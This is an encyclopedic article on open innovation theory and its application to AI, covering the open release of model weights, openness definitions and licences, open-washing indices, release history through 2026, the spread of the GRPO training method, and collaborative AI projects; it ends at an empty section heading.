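# Open innovation in AI research and the open release of model weights

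## What open innovation is, and what model weights are

Open innovation is the practice of deliberately letting knowledge move into and out of an organisation, instead of keeping all research and development in-house. For example, a company may buy a technology invented elsewhere, license out a patent it has no use for, or run a joint project with a university. Henry Chesbrough, a business scholar then at Harvard, gave the term its present meaning in a 2003 book, and management researchers have since written thousands of articles on it.

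In artificial intelligence (AI), the most disputed form of open innovation is publishing a trained model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Supporters value the research and competition that a release makes possible. Critics object that nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released, whatever people do with them.

### From closed to open innovation

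Closed innovation is the opposite of open innovation. Chesbrough (2003), in *The Era of Open Innovation*, summed it up as the belief that successful innovation requires control. A company generates its own ideas, then develops, manufactures, markets and services the results itself. It guards its patents so that competitors cannot profit from them, and it uses the money it earns by reaching the market first to fund more research. DuPont's central laboratories and AT&T's Bell Labs worked this way for most of the twentieth century.

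Towards the end of that century, two changes undermined the cycle in the United States. Skilled staff moved between employers more often, and venture capital (private money for young, risky firms) became easier to find. A researcher whose employer sat on a discovery could now leave and build a company around it. If that company succeeded, it usually looked outside for its next technology and did no basic research of its own. Profits from the discovery therefore went neither to the firm that had paid for it nor into new research. Chesbrough gave the example of Lucent, which inherited most of Bell Labs. Its competitor Cisco kept pace by partnering with and investing in start-ups, some of them founded by former Lucent employees.

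Open innovation, as set out in a 2003 book, was both a description and a recommendation. Bogers, Chesbrough and Moedas (2018) restate the idea in *Open innovation*, saying that firms can and should use outside ideas as well as their own, and outside as well as internal routes to market. Chesbrough and Bogers (2014) gave a tighter definition in *Explicating Open Innovation*: "a distributed innovation process based on purposively managed knowledge flows across organizational boundaries". These flows may or may not involve payment, but they have to suit the organisation's business model, meaning how it creates value and keeps a share of it.

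The important words are "purposively managed". Economists had known since the work of Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) that research produces spillovers, results that benefit people other than the firm that paid for them. Arrow reasoned that firms would therefore do less research than society would want, which is a standard argument for public subsidy. In that literature, spillovers were a cost of doing research that a firm could do little about. Chesbrough and Bogers propose that a firm can manage spillovers by setting up channels that bring in other people's and channels that send its own unused knowledge to others who can use it.

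### The companies that left Xerox

Much of the early evidence for this came from Xerox, which made its money from fast office copiers. In 1970 it opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where researchers invented Ethernet, a way of linking computers in a local network, and much of the graphical interface that desktop computers later adopted. Xerox saw little business in either. Chesbrough calls such projects "false negatives" because they look unpromising to the company that owns them but turn out to be valuable elsewhere. A company that looks only inward is prone to miss them, because their value often depends on a market it does not serve or a technology it lacks.

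Chesbrough traced 35 ventures that carried technology out of Xerox's research laboratories, including PARC, over the twenty years from 1979. A venture was included only if Xerox researchers had worked on the technology for at least a year, at least one of them had left with it, and the venture was a new legal company (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002, *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*). These rules leave out technologies that Xerox only licensed to others and technologies that went to established firms, where their effect would have been hard to separate from everything else the firm did.

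The best-known case is 3Com. Robert Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet at PARC, left in 1979, impatient with Xerox's indecision, and obtained a non-exclusive licence to its four Ethernet patents for a single payment of $1,000. Xerox kept the price low because it wanted the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation to adopt Ethernet, so that Digital's machines would work with Xerox's printers and workstations. The price did not account for any use of Ethernet outside Xerox's existing business. 3Com found such a use in cards that let IBM personal computers share files and printers. It sold them through independent dealers, whereas Xerox sold complete systems through its own sales force. By June 2000 the stock market valued 3Com at about 30% more than Xerox.

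That comparison somewhat favors 3Com, since June 2000 was only months after the peak of the boom in internet shares. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's closer look at six of the 35 ventures is more informative. Two of them, Metaphor and LiveWorks, copied much of Xerox's approach and sold entire systems without partners. The other four, including 3Com and the software company Adobe, ended up with business models very different from Xerox's and created substantial economic value. But the six were chosen to show a variety of approaches, not to be a representative sample, and nobody can observe what Ethernet would have earned had it stayed inside Xerox. The study is good evidence that a technology's value depends on the business around it. It is weaker evidence that a company benefits from letting its technology go, and in Xerox's case most of the gain went to others.

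It is also hard for a parent company to spin off a business and still keep some control over it. Chesbrough points out in *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* that a young company needs room to experiment, and that the arrangements that provide this room can conflict with those that coordinate it with its parent.

### Directions of flow, and who pays

Knowledge can cross an organisation's boundary in either direction. Inbound (or "outside-in") open innovation brings it in, as when a firm scouts for inventions, licenses others' patents, funds university research or runs a public competition. Outbound (or "inside-out") open innovation lets knowledge out through licences, donations or new companies. Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, did both in the early 2000s. It aimed to take half of its innovations from outside within five years, up from an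 estimated 10%, and one of its successes was a $5 electric toothbrush devised by four entrepreneurs in Cleveland. It also adopted a rule that if none of its businesses used an idea from its laboratories within three years, it would offer the idea to other firms, even direct competitors. In coupled open innovation, the partners in a joint project, such as an alliance or a research consortium, each contribute knowledge and take some away.

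Researchers have studied these directions unevenly. A 2013 review by West and Bogers, which Chesbrough and Bogers cite, covered 165 articles, of which 118 dealt with inbound flows, 70 with coupled ones and 50 with outbound ones (some articles covered more than one). Publishing a model's weights is an outbound flow, the least studied of the three.

In 2010 Linus Dahlander and David Gann added a second distinction, between flows that involve payment and flows that do not. Dahlander, Gann and Wallin (2021), in *How open is innovation?*, look back on that work and explain its purpose. Early studies tended to ask how open a firm was, as if openness were a single dial, and they dwelt on the benefits. Splitting the flows by direction and by payment gives four kinds of openness, each with advantages and drawbacks of its own:

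- **Sourcing** means taking in outside knowledge without paying for it.
- **Acquiring** means buying it.
- **Revealing** means letting one's own knowledge out without direct payment.
- **Selling** means letting it out for money, for instance under a licence.

Even when knowledge is free, a firm has to find it, judge it and fit it to its own work. A firm that does no research itself may be unable to do any of this. Management scholars call this ability "absorptive capacity", a term Cohen and Levinthal introduced in 1990.

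### Training, weights and fine-tuning

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has two parts, an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture is a fixed set of instructions for which numbers the computer multiplies and adds, and in what order, to turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights are the numbers used in these calculations, and large models have billions of them.

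Training is the process that sets the weights. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The computer takes a passage from an enormous collection of text, predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and compares the prediction with what the passage really contains. A formula turns the mismatch into a single number, the loss. Calculus then yields a slope for each weight, which shows how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and the computer moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction:

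new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

It repeats this many times with new text, and the predictions gradually improve. Developers usually then train the model further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This training also works by changing the weights.

Almost all the expense of a model is in producing the final weights. After training, they can be stored in an ordinary file. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an inexpensive portable drive. Anyone who has the file, knows the architecture and owns or rents a powerful enough computer can run the model without the training data or the developer's permission for each use.

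People who download the weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the finished weights and uses far fewer examples, so it costs a tiny fraction of the original training. It can make a model better at Welsh or at drafting contracts, but it can also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The result is a derivative model with its own weights, which its maker can also publish.

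Instead of handing over the file, a developer can offer access through a service. The user sends text to servers run by the developer, or by a cloud company licensed to host the model. The model runs there, and the user receives only its answer. Other companies' software can connect in the same way through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands for sending requests and receiving results. A model that outsiders can use only in this way is a closed model. Its developer can charge for each request, keep records, block a customer, and correct or withdraw the model at short notice. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies the examples, and the altered weights stay on the developer's servers.

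### Where AI practices belong, and where they fit badly

Familiar events in the AI industry fall into the four types without much forcing.

| | Without payment | With payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge comes in** | Sourcing: researchers read a rival's paper and use its method | Acquiring: a company buys a start-up for its staff and technology |
| **Knowledge goes out** | Revealing: a developer publishes a model's weights | Selling: a developer charges for access to a model on its servers |

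The two entries in the bottom row need some qualification. Paid access lets customers use a model, but the developer keeps the knowledge inside it. Customers get nothing like the Ethernet patents that Metcalfe took to 3Com, although the model's answers do contain some of that knowledge, and a competitor can train another model on them.

Published weights are an even poorer fit for the 2014 definition of open innovation, which covers flows that an organisation manages to suit its business model. A developer chooses which model to release, when, and under what licence, but has little control after that. Partners, rivals, students and criminals can all get the file, and copies spread to machines the developer doesn't know about. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue people it can identify, but no way to disable their copies. In economists' older terms, the developer has deliberately created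 a spillover.

Dahlander and colleagues recount an episode that helps show the difference. In 2014, some 270,000 people used their Facebook accounts to log in to an app whose maker passed their personal data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook's rules at the time also let app developers collect information about those users' friends without the friends' consent. Facebook later changed the rules, too late for the data already taken, but the change could stop further collection because apps had to request the data from Facebook. People who have downloaded a model's weights don't need to request anything more from its developer.

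A rival definition of "open" suits published weights better in one respect. For Carliss Baldwin and Eric von Hippel, whose 2011 definition Chesbrough and Bogers discuss, an innovation is open when all the information about it is a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded. A downloadable file comes close to that. But a developer can publish weights while keeping its training data and methods secret, so the public gets the product without all the information about it. Such a release falls between the two definitions. Chesbrough and Bogers consider the difference between them more a matter of emphasis than of principle, and they point to firms that practise selective revealing, giving some knowledge away while holding back the parts that earn money. Many weight releases fit that description well, though the developer still gives up control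 over what it releases.

### Is the idea new, and is more openness better?

Trott and Hartmann argued in their 2009 critique of open innovation, "Old Wine in New Bottles", that closed innovation was a straw man, since no company had ever followed it, and that firms had always drawn on outside knowledge. Chesbrough and Bogers reply that the critique addresses only the 2003 book, which was partly for managers, and overlooks the changes that book described, such as staff mobility and the growth of venture capital. They claim only that the separate practices now combine into a new way of managing research, not that the practices themselves were new.

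The reply concedes a good deal, and it comes from Chesbrough, who popularised the term, and his close collaborator Bogers. Chesbrough had observed in 2003 that Hollywood had innovated through networks of independent partners for decades, while the nuclear-reactor industry remained essentially closed. The historian of technology David Mowery raised a different objection, also in 2009, arguing that industry was returning to a pattern common in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Chesbrough and Bogers answer that venture capital and large government budgets for university research had no equivalent then, but they accept Mowery's point that open innovation depends on the institutions around it and may not work everywhere. The term is safest as a name for a family of practices, since the claim that it marks a break in industrial history is much more doubtful.

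A more practical objection is that openness helps firms only up to a point. In a 2006 study that became the most cited journal article on the subject, Laursen and Salter used survey data on British manufacturers to compare the range of outside sources each firm drew on, such as suppliers, customers and universities, with its success in innovating. Firms that used a wider range of sources did better, up to the point where the burden of managing more contacts outweighed what the firm learned from them. *Open Innovation in the Age of AI* (Holgersson, Dahlander and colleagues, 2024) discusses this result alongside a later study by Schäper and colleagues, who found an S-shaped curve for financial performance, in which moderate levels of open innovation can improve results considerably, but at very high levels complexity and coordination reduce the returns.

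Advocates of open innovation have mostly accepted these findings. Holgersson and colleagues, including Chesbrough, conclude that firms have to balance their open activities and sometimes close them down. This is partly because attention is limited. When a company invites ideas from the public, they can arrive faster than its experts can judge them. An AI laboratory that tries to follow every new paper has the same problem.

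Both curves bend because relationships with outsiders take effort to manage. A developer that posts weights for download need not manage any such relationships, so neither curve is a good basis for judging whether to publish weights. Publishing them has other drawbacks. It helps competitors, and people may do harm with a model that the developer can no longer withdraw.

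## What developers release, and under what terms

A developer that publishes a model must decide which parts of its work to release and what people may legally do with them. The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats these as separate matters. Kalra (2025), in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, explains that "completeness" refers to the components a developer releases and "openness" to the licences attached to them. Much of the dispute over the phrase "open-source AI" arises because companies attach a permissive licence to a very incomplete release.

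### What an outsider can do with each part

The architecture alone is of little use to most people, who would still have to pay for all the training to get a working model.

If the developer also releases the weights, outsiders can run the model and fine-tune it, even on confidential documents that the developer must not see. They can also inspect the model's internal calculations as it runs, which an ordinary API does not allow. But they cannot look up where a behaviour came from, because the weights hold no readable record of the training text. Someone who wants to know whether the model learned from a particular book can only test it and guess.

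Training code means the programs that clean and filter the text and run the training, along with their settings. A team that has this code can train its own model in the same way on other text, even without the original data. If developers release only the data, other teams have to work out the settings and filtering themselves.

*Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026) distinguishes four degrees to which developers can disclose training data. A list of sources mainly helps people check whether a developer had the right to use their work. The exact proportion of each source is useful for theoretical study, and the filtering method is useful for replication. The full dataset is most useful to developers of new open models. Some companies publish their small fine-tuning dataset but not the much larger one they used for pretraining. A company that builds on another developer's model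 also inherits any gaps in that model's disclosure.

Checkpoints are copies of the weights that a developer saves at intervals during training. They let researchers study how a model learns as well as what it has learned by the end. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes an experiment on Olmo, a family of models from the non-profit laboratory Ai2. Researchers added new information to the training data and observed how the model memorised and forgot it. They needed both the full dataset and the checkpoints to do this.

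Most developers publish test scores with a model, and anyone who has the weights can rerun the tests if they know how the developer ran them. *GLM-5.3*, a review by the Italian technology firm noze of a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, shows why those details matter. Z.ai reported how many tasks its model completed in "2h" on one test. It disclosed in a footnote that it had adjusted the hours for each model's output speed, so the competing models could produce equal amounts of text but did not have equal time. noze considers this choice defensible, but few readers of the headline table would have guessed it.

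Documentation ranges from a model card, a short summary of a model's design and purpose, to a peer-reviewed paper. It can make up for some of what a developer withholds. According to Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, the Chinese company DeepSeek revealed little about the dataset behind its R1 model but described a training technique called GRPO clearly enough for other laboratories to adopt it quickly. Other documentation gives almost no detail. Meta's paper on Llama 2 described the training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources", adding only that none of it came from Meta's own products or services. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, consider that wording an attempt to limit Meta's legal exposure.

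### The Open Source Initiative's definition

For ordinary software, "open source" has had a widely accepted meaning since the late 1990s. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the definition and approves licences that satisfy it. The definition requires a program to come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. Trained models had no agreed equivalent. In October 2024, after about two years of consultation, the OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition.

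Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer has to provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. A developer that releases only weights must meet the same conditions to call them open source, so even weights under a permissive licence don't qualify if the training code is missing.

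The requirement for data information, as opposed to the data, was a compromise. In its accompanying notes, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the organisation sorts training data into four classes:

- Developers must share data that the law lets anyone copy and pass on.
- For data that is public but might disappear, such as web pages, they must say where they found it.
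- They must do the same for data that others can obtain, including for a fee.
- They must describe data they cannot share, such as medical records, so thoroughly that a hospital could assemble a matching set from its own patients.

The notes are stricter than the definition, which requires developers to list publicly available data but does not clearly require them to supply a copy.

The OSI's main reason was that a developer may have the right to train on a text but not to redistribute it. All Things Open says this is the case under the European Union's copyright exceptions for text and data mining. The OSI argued that a definition requiring every dataset would have limited open-source AI to a tiny niche and excluded it from fields like medicine. Volunteers who examined existing systems for the OSI had also concluded that the code for training and data processing was more important than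 the data to someone modifying a model.

Many free-software advocates thought the compromise gave away too much. Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends users' rights over software, complained that the public could not reproduce a system without its training data. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) blamed the OSI's unwillingness to publish a definition that no existing system could meet, which he thought had favoured companies with systems already on the market. He wanted the OSI to reissue the text as recommendations, though he wasn't sure that fully public training data was the only acceptable answer. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original software definition, and Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, were also early critics, and neither had changed their mind when FOSS Force (2025) asked a year later.

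Meta objected for the opposite reason. It called Llama open source without disclosing everything that went into it, and a spokesperson said in Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) that no single definition could capture the complexity of modern models.

Whether the OSI's definition requires enough disclosure depends on what people want to change. An insurer that wants a model to sort claims will fine-tune the weights, just as the original developer would, and the definition gives it everything it needs to do so without the training data. A researcher who wants to know how a model would behave if it had not been trained on a certain collection of books has to remove them and retrain it. Under the definition, the researcher may get only a description of some of the data, and a model retrained without that data would differ from the original in more than the books.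 Kühn is right that the definition falls short of reproducibility, but his stricter standard would exclude any model trained on data its developer cannot lawfully share. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that the European Union could get round this dispute by making the OSI's definition the minimum for public funding and rewarding developers who disclose more.

The OSI addressed open weights again on 16 September 2026, after scores of companies had publicly supported them. It agreed with the companies that open weights widen access and maintain competition, and said they have clear benefits over closed models. But it held that weights alone let people exercise only some of the four freedoms, and those only partly, because users cannot fully study a model without its code and data information. The OSI overstated slightly when it claimed that open-weight models come with no other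 components, since a number of developers also publish some of their code or data.

### Licences

The best-known permissive licences are MIT and Apache 2.0, both written for ordinary software. The MIT licence is a few sentences long and lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 grants much the same rights at greater length and adds explicit permission to use the contributors' patents. Neither restricts who may use the work or for what purpose.

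Meta's community licence for Llama also lets most people use and modify the model and sell products built on it, but with conditions. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires anyone who distributes the model to include an attribution notice and obey Meta's use policy. A company with more than 700 million monthly users must ask for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Meta counts users in the month before the model's release, so a company that passes the threshold later is not affected. Fortune (2023) described the same clause in the Llama 2 licence as a move to lock out rivals.

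Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits uses such as generating fake reviews. It also withholds the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals living in the European Union and companies with their main office there, although they may use other people's products that contain the models. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal, so the exclusion covers the whole family.

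Any of these limits breaks the OSI's rule that people may use a system for any purpose. Some limits are meant to prevent harm rather than protect a business. BigScience, an international research collaboration, disclosed almost everything about its BLOOM model but chose a licence that forbids certain harmful uses, so BLOOM also fell short of the OSI's definition.

It is unclear how well these restrictions would hold up in court. Software licences rest on copyright, and courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights, which are calculated by a computer rather than written by a person. The OSI takes no position on this. If copyright does not cover weights, a restrictive licence would probably still bind people who accepted it as a contract, but would be much harder to enforce against someone who got the file from a third party.

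### Open-washing and how to measure it

"Open-washing" means taking credit for openness while withholding most of what others would need to examine or rebuild a model. To study this practice, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University, surveyed 40 text generators and six image generators whose makers described them as open. They scored each system on 14 criteria, including training data, code, scientific papers and licences, giving 1 for open, 0.5 for partly open and 0 for closed.

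Liesenfeld and Dingemanse illustrated the method with two models labelled open source. For BloomZ, a version of BLOOM that follows instructions, BigScience published the code for training, fine-tuning and running the model, and documented its data in detail. For Llama 2, Meta published only scripts for running the model and required users to request access to the weights. It withheld the million or more human judgments it had used for fine-tuning. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse ranked the big commercial developers, including Google, Microsoft and Mistral, low in their table. The researchers were concerned about the open-source label partly because the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, which gives companies a reason to claim the label.

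Their survey grew into the European Open Source AI Index, which links every judgment to public evidence. On 27 August 2026 it listed 123 systems, apparently from most to least open. Apertus, a Swiss model, was second and Olmo 3 was fourth. OpenAI's gpt-oss was 61st, Llama 4 was 86th and Z.ai's GLM-5 was 88th. Lumo, a chatbot from the privacy company Proton, was last. Dingemanse (2025) had criticised Proton for advertising Lumo's code as "fully open source" without making clear which models it ran on.

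The ranking depends heavily on counting all 14 points equally. Two of the points are for weights, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned version, and a peer-reviewed paper counts for as much as either. Under the index's criteria, which Ecosyste.ms' *main-database* reproduces, an approved licence that covers only the weights earns half a point. A developer that published both sets of weights under the MIT licence and nothing else would therefore score 2.5 out of 14, or 18%. The same release would score at least 6 out of 18, or 33%, under the *Openness Index Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Equal weighting also helps explain why GLM-5, which had an MIT licence, ranked two places below Llama 4, which came with many restrictions. That order is close to useless for a business choosing a model to build on. The index is a better guide for a researcher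 who wants to know how a model was made, but even a good mark for data needs checking, because any one of the four kinds of disclosure is enough to earn it, as Blankvoort acknowledges.

Some users think the charge of open-washing misses what matters to them. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, found that its members judge openness by what they can do with the files, most of all the weights. The study's conclusion that partial releases can still support a good deal of innovation is fair, but weights are usually enough for members of such a forum, so their satisfaction is little evidence of what an auditor needs. The charge is also weaker when a company describes its release accurately. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, consistently calls its Kimi K3 "open weight", as the software developer Simon Willison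 (2026) noted.

### From GPT-2 to the releases of 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version with 124 million. It feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It released two intermediate sizes in May and August, while it and outside partners looked for signs of misuse. It published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had published their own replica. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI released no weights and sold access through an API.

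In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of the first Llama only to researchers who applied, and only for non-commercial use. Within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. In July Meta let anyone download Llama 2 and use it commercially under its community licence.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025, after using a custom licence for its previous model. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) credits this choice of licence with persuading many other developers, especially Chinese ones, to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 that year. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under Apache 2.0, but did not release the training data. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, in Scientific American, notes that OpenAI and Google still offer their most capable systems only as a service.

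In 2026 Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0 for their open models, while the leading Chinese developers added conditions aimed mostly at companies that sell access to other people's models. The July licence for Kimi K3 requires such companies to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Alibaba attached a revenue threshold to the largest Qwen3.8 model but released a much smaller model under Apache 2.0, according to Forkast.

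Z.ai used the MIT licence up to GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.3, in August, it kept nearly all of the MIT wording but added a clause requiring hosting companies with more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months, including affiliates' revenue, to pass a security review on Z.ai's terms before any commercial use. noze points out that the licence works just like MIT for nearly everyone else. Brand and Lambert are more critical, because the English text never defines "affiliates". Z.ai also held back the weights for about two weeks after announcing the model, citing cybersecurity risk, compared with OpenAI's nine-month delay for GPT-2.

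### Four models compared

The table shows what a third party can do with GLM-5.3, Llama 4, Olmo 3 and Apertus, a model from a Swiss public programme. Olmo 3 and Apertus both have Apache 2.0 licences.

| | GLM-5.3 | Llama 4 | Olmo 3 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run it** | Yes | Yes, outside the EU | Yes | Yes |
| **Alter it** | Yes | Yes, outside the EU and within Meta's use policy | Yes | Yes |
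| **Sell it or services based on it** | Yes, but hosting companies with revenue above $10 billion need Z.ai's review | Yes, outside the EU and with attribution, but companies that had over 700 million monthly users at release need Meta's permission | Yes | Yes |
| **Audit it** | Weights and behaviour only | Weights and behaviour only | Yes, including data, code and checkpoints | Yes, including data and code |
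| **Rebuild it** | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power | Yes, with enough computing power |

"Rebuild" here means making a model that is substantially equivalent. Even the original developers have trouble repeating a training run exactly, and few organisations could afford to train Apertus again, since it has 70 billion weights. Many more people can use the published data and code to audit the model, for instance by checking whether the questions in a test were in the training data.

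Permission to run a model is also less useful to people who lack the hardware. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 750 gigabytes even at one byte each, so it needs a cluster of specialised chips. Olmo 3's largest version has 32 billion weights and fits on a well-equipped workstation. Z.ai also offers a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the plain MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded it nearly five times as often as the full version, though it is unclear from the figures how much of this was due to its size and how much to its licence.

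## How AI knowledge crosses the boundaries of a laboratory

Published weights give outsiders a finished model but reveal little about how to make the next one. Laboratories learn how to do this from each other's papers and code, public tests, the people they hire and joint projects.

AI researchers usually post their papers online without waiting for journal review. In 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. Papers often leave out practical details, so competitors learn more when researchers also share their code, which contains the settings that made the method work.

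Public benchmarks and contests help researchers decide which of the many published methods deserve their time. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, with an error rate of about 15% against 26% for the runner-up. The winners used a neural network, and within a few years almost everyone in the field did the same.

Staff who change employers take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. The eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper all later left Google, most of them for start-ups. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and two of Mistral's three founders had worked on Meta's first Llama model. An employer can stop departing staff from taking documents, but not from remembering what they learned. California, home to many of the leading laboratories, does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from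 joining a competitor.

### How GRPO spread

DeepSeek researchers introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a small model for mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a computer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The researchers relied heavily on other people's published work. GRPO is a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, and the training questions were related to two public benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH.

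A score alone is a poor guide to how much the weights should change, because 0.6 may be good on a hard question and poor on an easy one. PPO therefore compares each score with a baseline, which is the expected score. A second network, the value model, estimates the baseline. It is typically about as large as the model being trained and requires much more memory and computation. It is also hard to train accurately, because it must make an estimate at every word or word fragment, while the actual score usually comes only at the end of the answer.

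GRPO has no value model. The model in training answers the same question several times, and the group's average score becomes the baseline. If the G answers to a question receive scores r₁ to r_G, the group-relative advantage of answer i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers a question four times and gets it right once, scoring 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the model had been right three times out of four, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a rare success changes the weights more than a common one.

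Two other parts of the formula keep training stable. One limits how much a single update can change the probability of each word, and the other penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

GRPO saves memory but needs many answers to each question, 64 in DeepSeek's case. Training on about 144,000 questions raised the model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The model also improved on CMATH, a Chinese test whose questions were not part of this training. These results show that the training worked, but they don't show whether PPO would have worked as well if given more memory.

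GRPO became widely known only in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had first used the method on a preliminary model, R1-Zero, without showing it any reasoning written by people. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek scored the model's answers with simple rules, such as whether the final answer matched the known one or whether a program ran correctly. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers dealt with this by first training R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternating reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning.

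Other laboratories quickly adopted GRPO. Meta researchers used it to train a model to repair software, scoring each proposed repair by its similarity to the human programmers' repair. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the model solved 41.0% of the problems in a human-checked version of the SWE-bench test. Blankvoort plotted how often the term "GRPO" appeared in research papers and found that its use rose very quickly after R1, though mentions are only a rough measure of how many researchers used the method. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), whose authors also adopted GRPO, attributes the method's popularity to its efficiency and R1's success. That seems right, since the full formula had been public for eleven months before R1 showed what the method could do.

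Adopters also changed the method. DAPO, a version from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, skips any question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, since every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing. It also drops the penalty for drifting, lets the probability of unlikely words rise further, and counts every word in the group equally, whereas GRPO gives less weight to each word of a long answer. Researchers in Singapore proposed Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, because that division gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates all three versions through that standard deviation. *AgentMath* (2025) describes a system that combines GRPO with two of DAPO's changes, and *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO*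 (2026) cites about a dozen more variants. DeepSeek earned nothing directly from this work, but it can use every published improvement without paying for the research.

### Joint projects

The laboratories that adopted GRPO needed no agreement with DeepSeek, whereas the partners in a coupled project have to settle who contributes what and who controls the result.

| Project | Who contributes what | Who controls the result |
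|---|---|---|
| **EleutherAI**, from 2020 | Volunteers wrote code and assembled data. Google and later CoreWeave, a cloud company, provided computing power. | Nobody exclusively, since the main models have an Apache 2.0 licence |
| **BigScience's BLOOM**, 2021–22 | About 1,000 researchers gave their time, the company Hugging Face coordinated them, and French public bodies provided a supercomputer. | Anyone can use the weights, except for the harmful purposes that the licence forbids |
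| **PyTorch**, a foundation since 2022 | Meta handed over the project. Meta, AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia took seats on the first board. | The non-profit Linux Foundation hosts it, and its maintainers make the technical decisions |
| **Agentic AI Foundation**, from 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block donated software and standards for AI agents. | The Linux Foundation hosts it |
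| **Nemotron Coalition**, from 2026 | Nvidia provides computing power and develops a base model with Mistral. Other members offer data, tests and expertise. | The partners plan an open release, and Nvidia will base its Nemotron 4 models on the result |

EleutherAI began as a group on the chat service Discord that wanted to build an open counterpart to GPT-3. It published The Pile, an 886-gigabyte collection of training text, and in 2022 a model with 20 billion weights. Microsoft and Nvidia used The Pile to train a model of their own. The volunteers needed donated computing power to train their larger models. The Pile also contained copyrighted books and video subtitles that its makers had no clear right to distribute. In 2025 EleutherAI released a replacement, built only from works whose licences permit such use.

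Meta created PyTorch, a software library for building and training neural networks. Meta's competitors also depended on the library, but as its sole owner, Meta could have steered it towards its own needs. Moving PyTorch to a foundation gave those competitors a formal role. The Agentic AI Foundation applies the same arrangement to software that connects AI agents to other programs.

Nvidia has kept a more central role in the Nemotron Coalition, which it launched in March 2026 with eight other companies. Four more members joined in June. Nvidia says it expects Cursor, which makes a programming tool, to supply coding tests and the Indian company Sarvam AI to contribute its expertise in languages. It has not disclosed how much computing power it will provide itself. An open release would let all the members use the base model, but they would still depend on Nvidia's computers to train a successor.

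### Less disclosure from the leading laboratories

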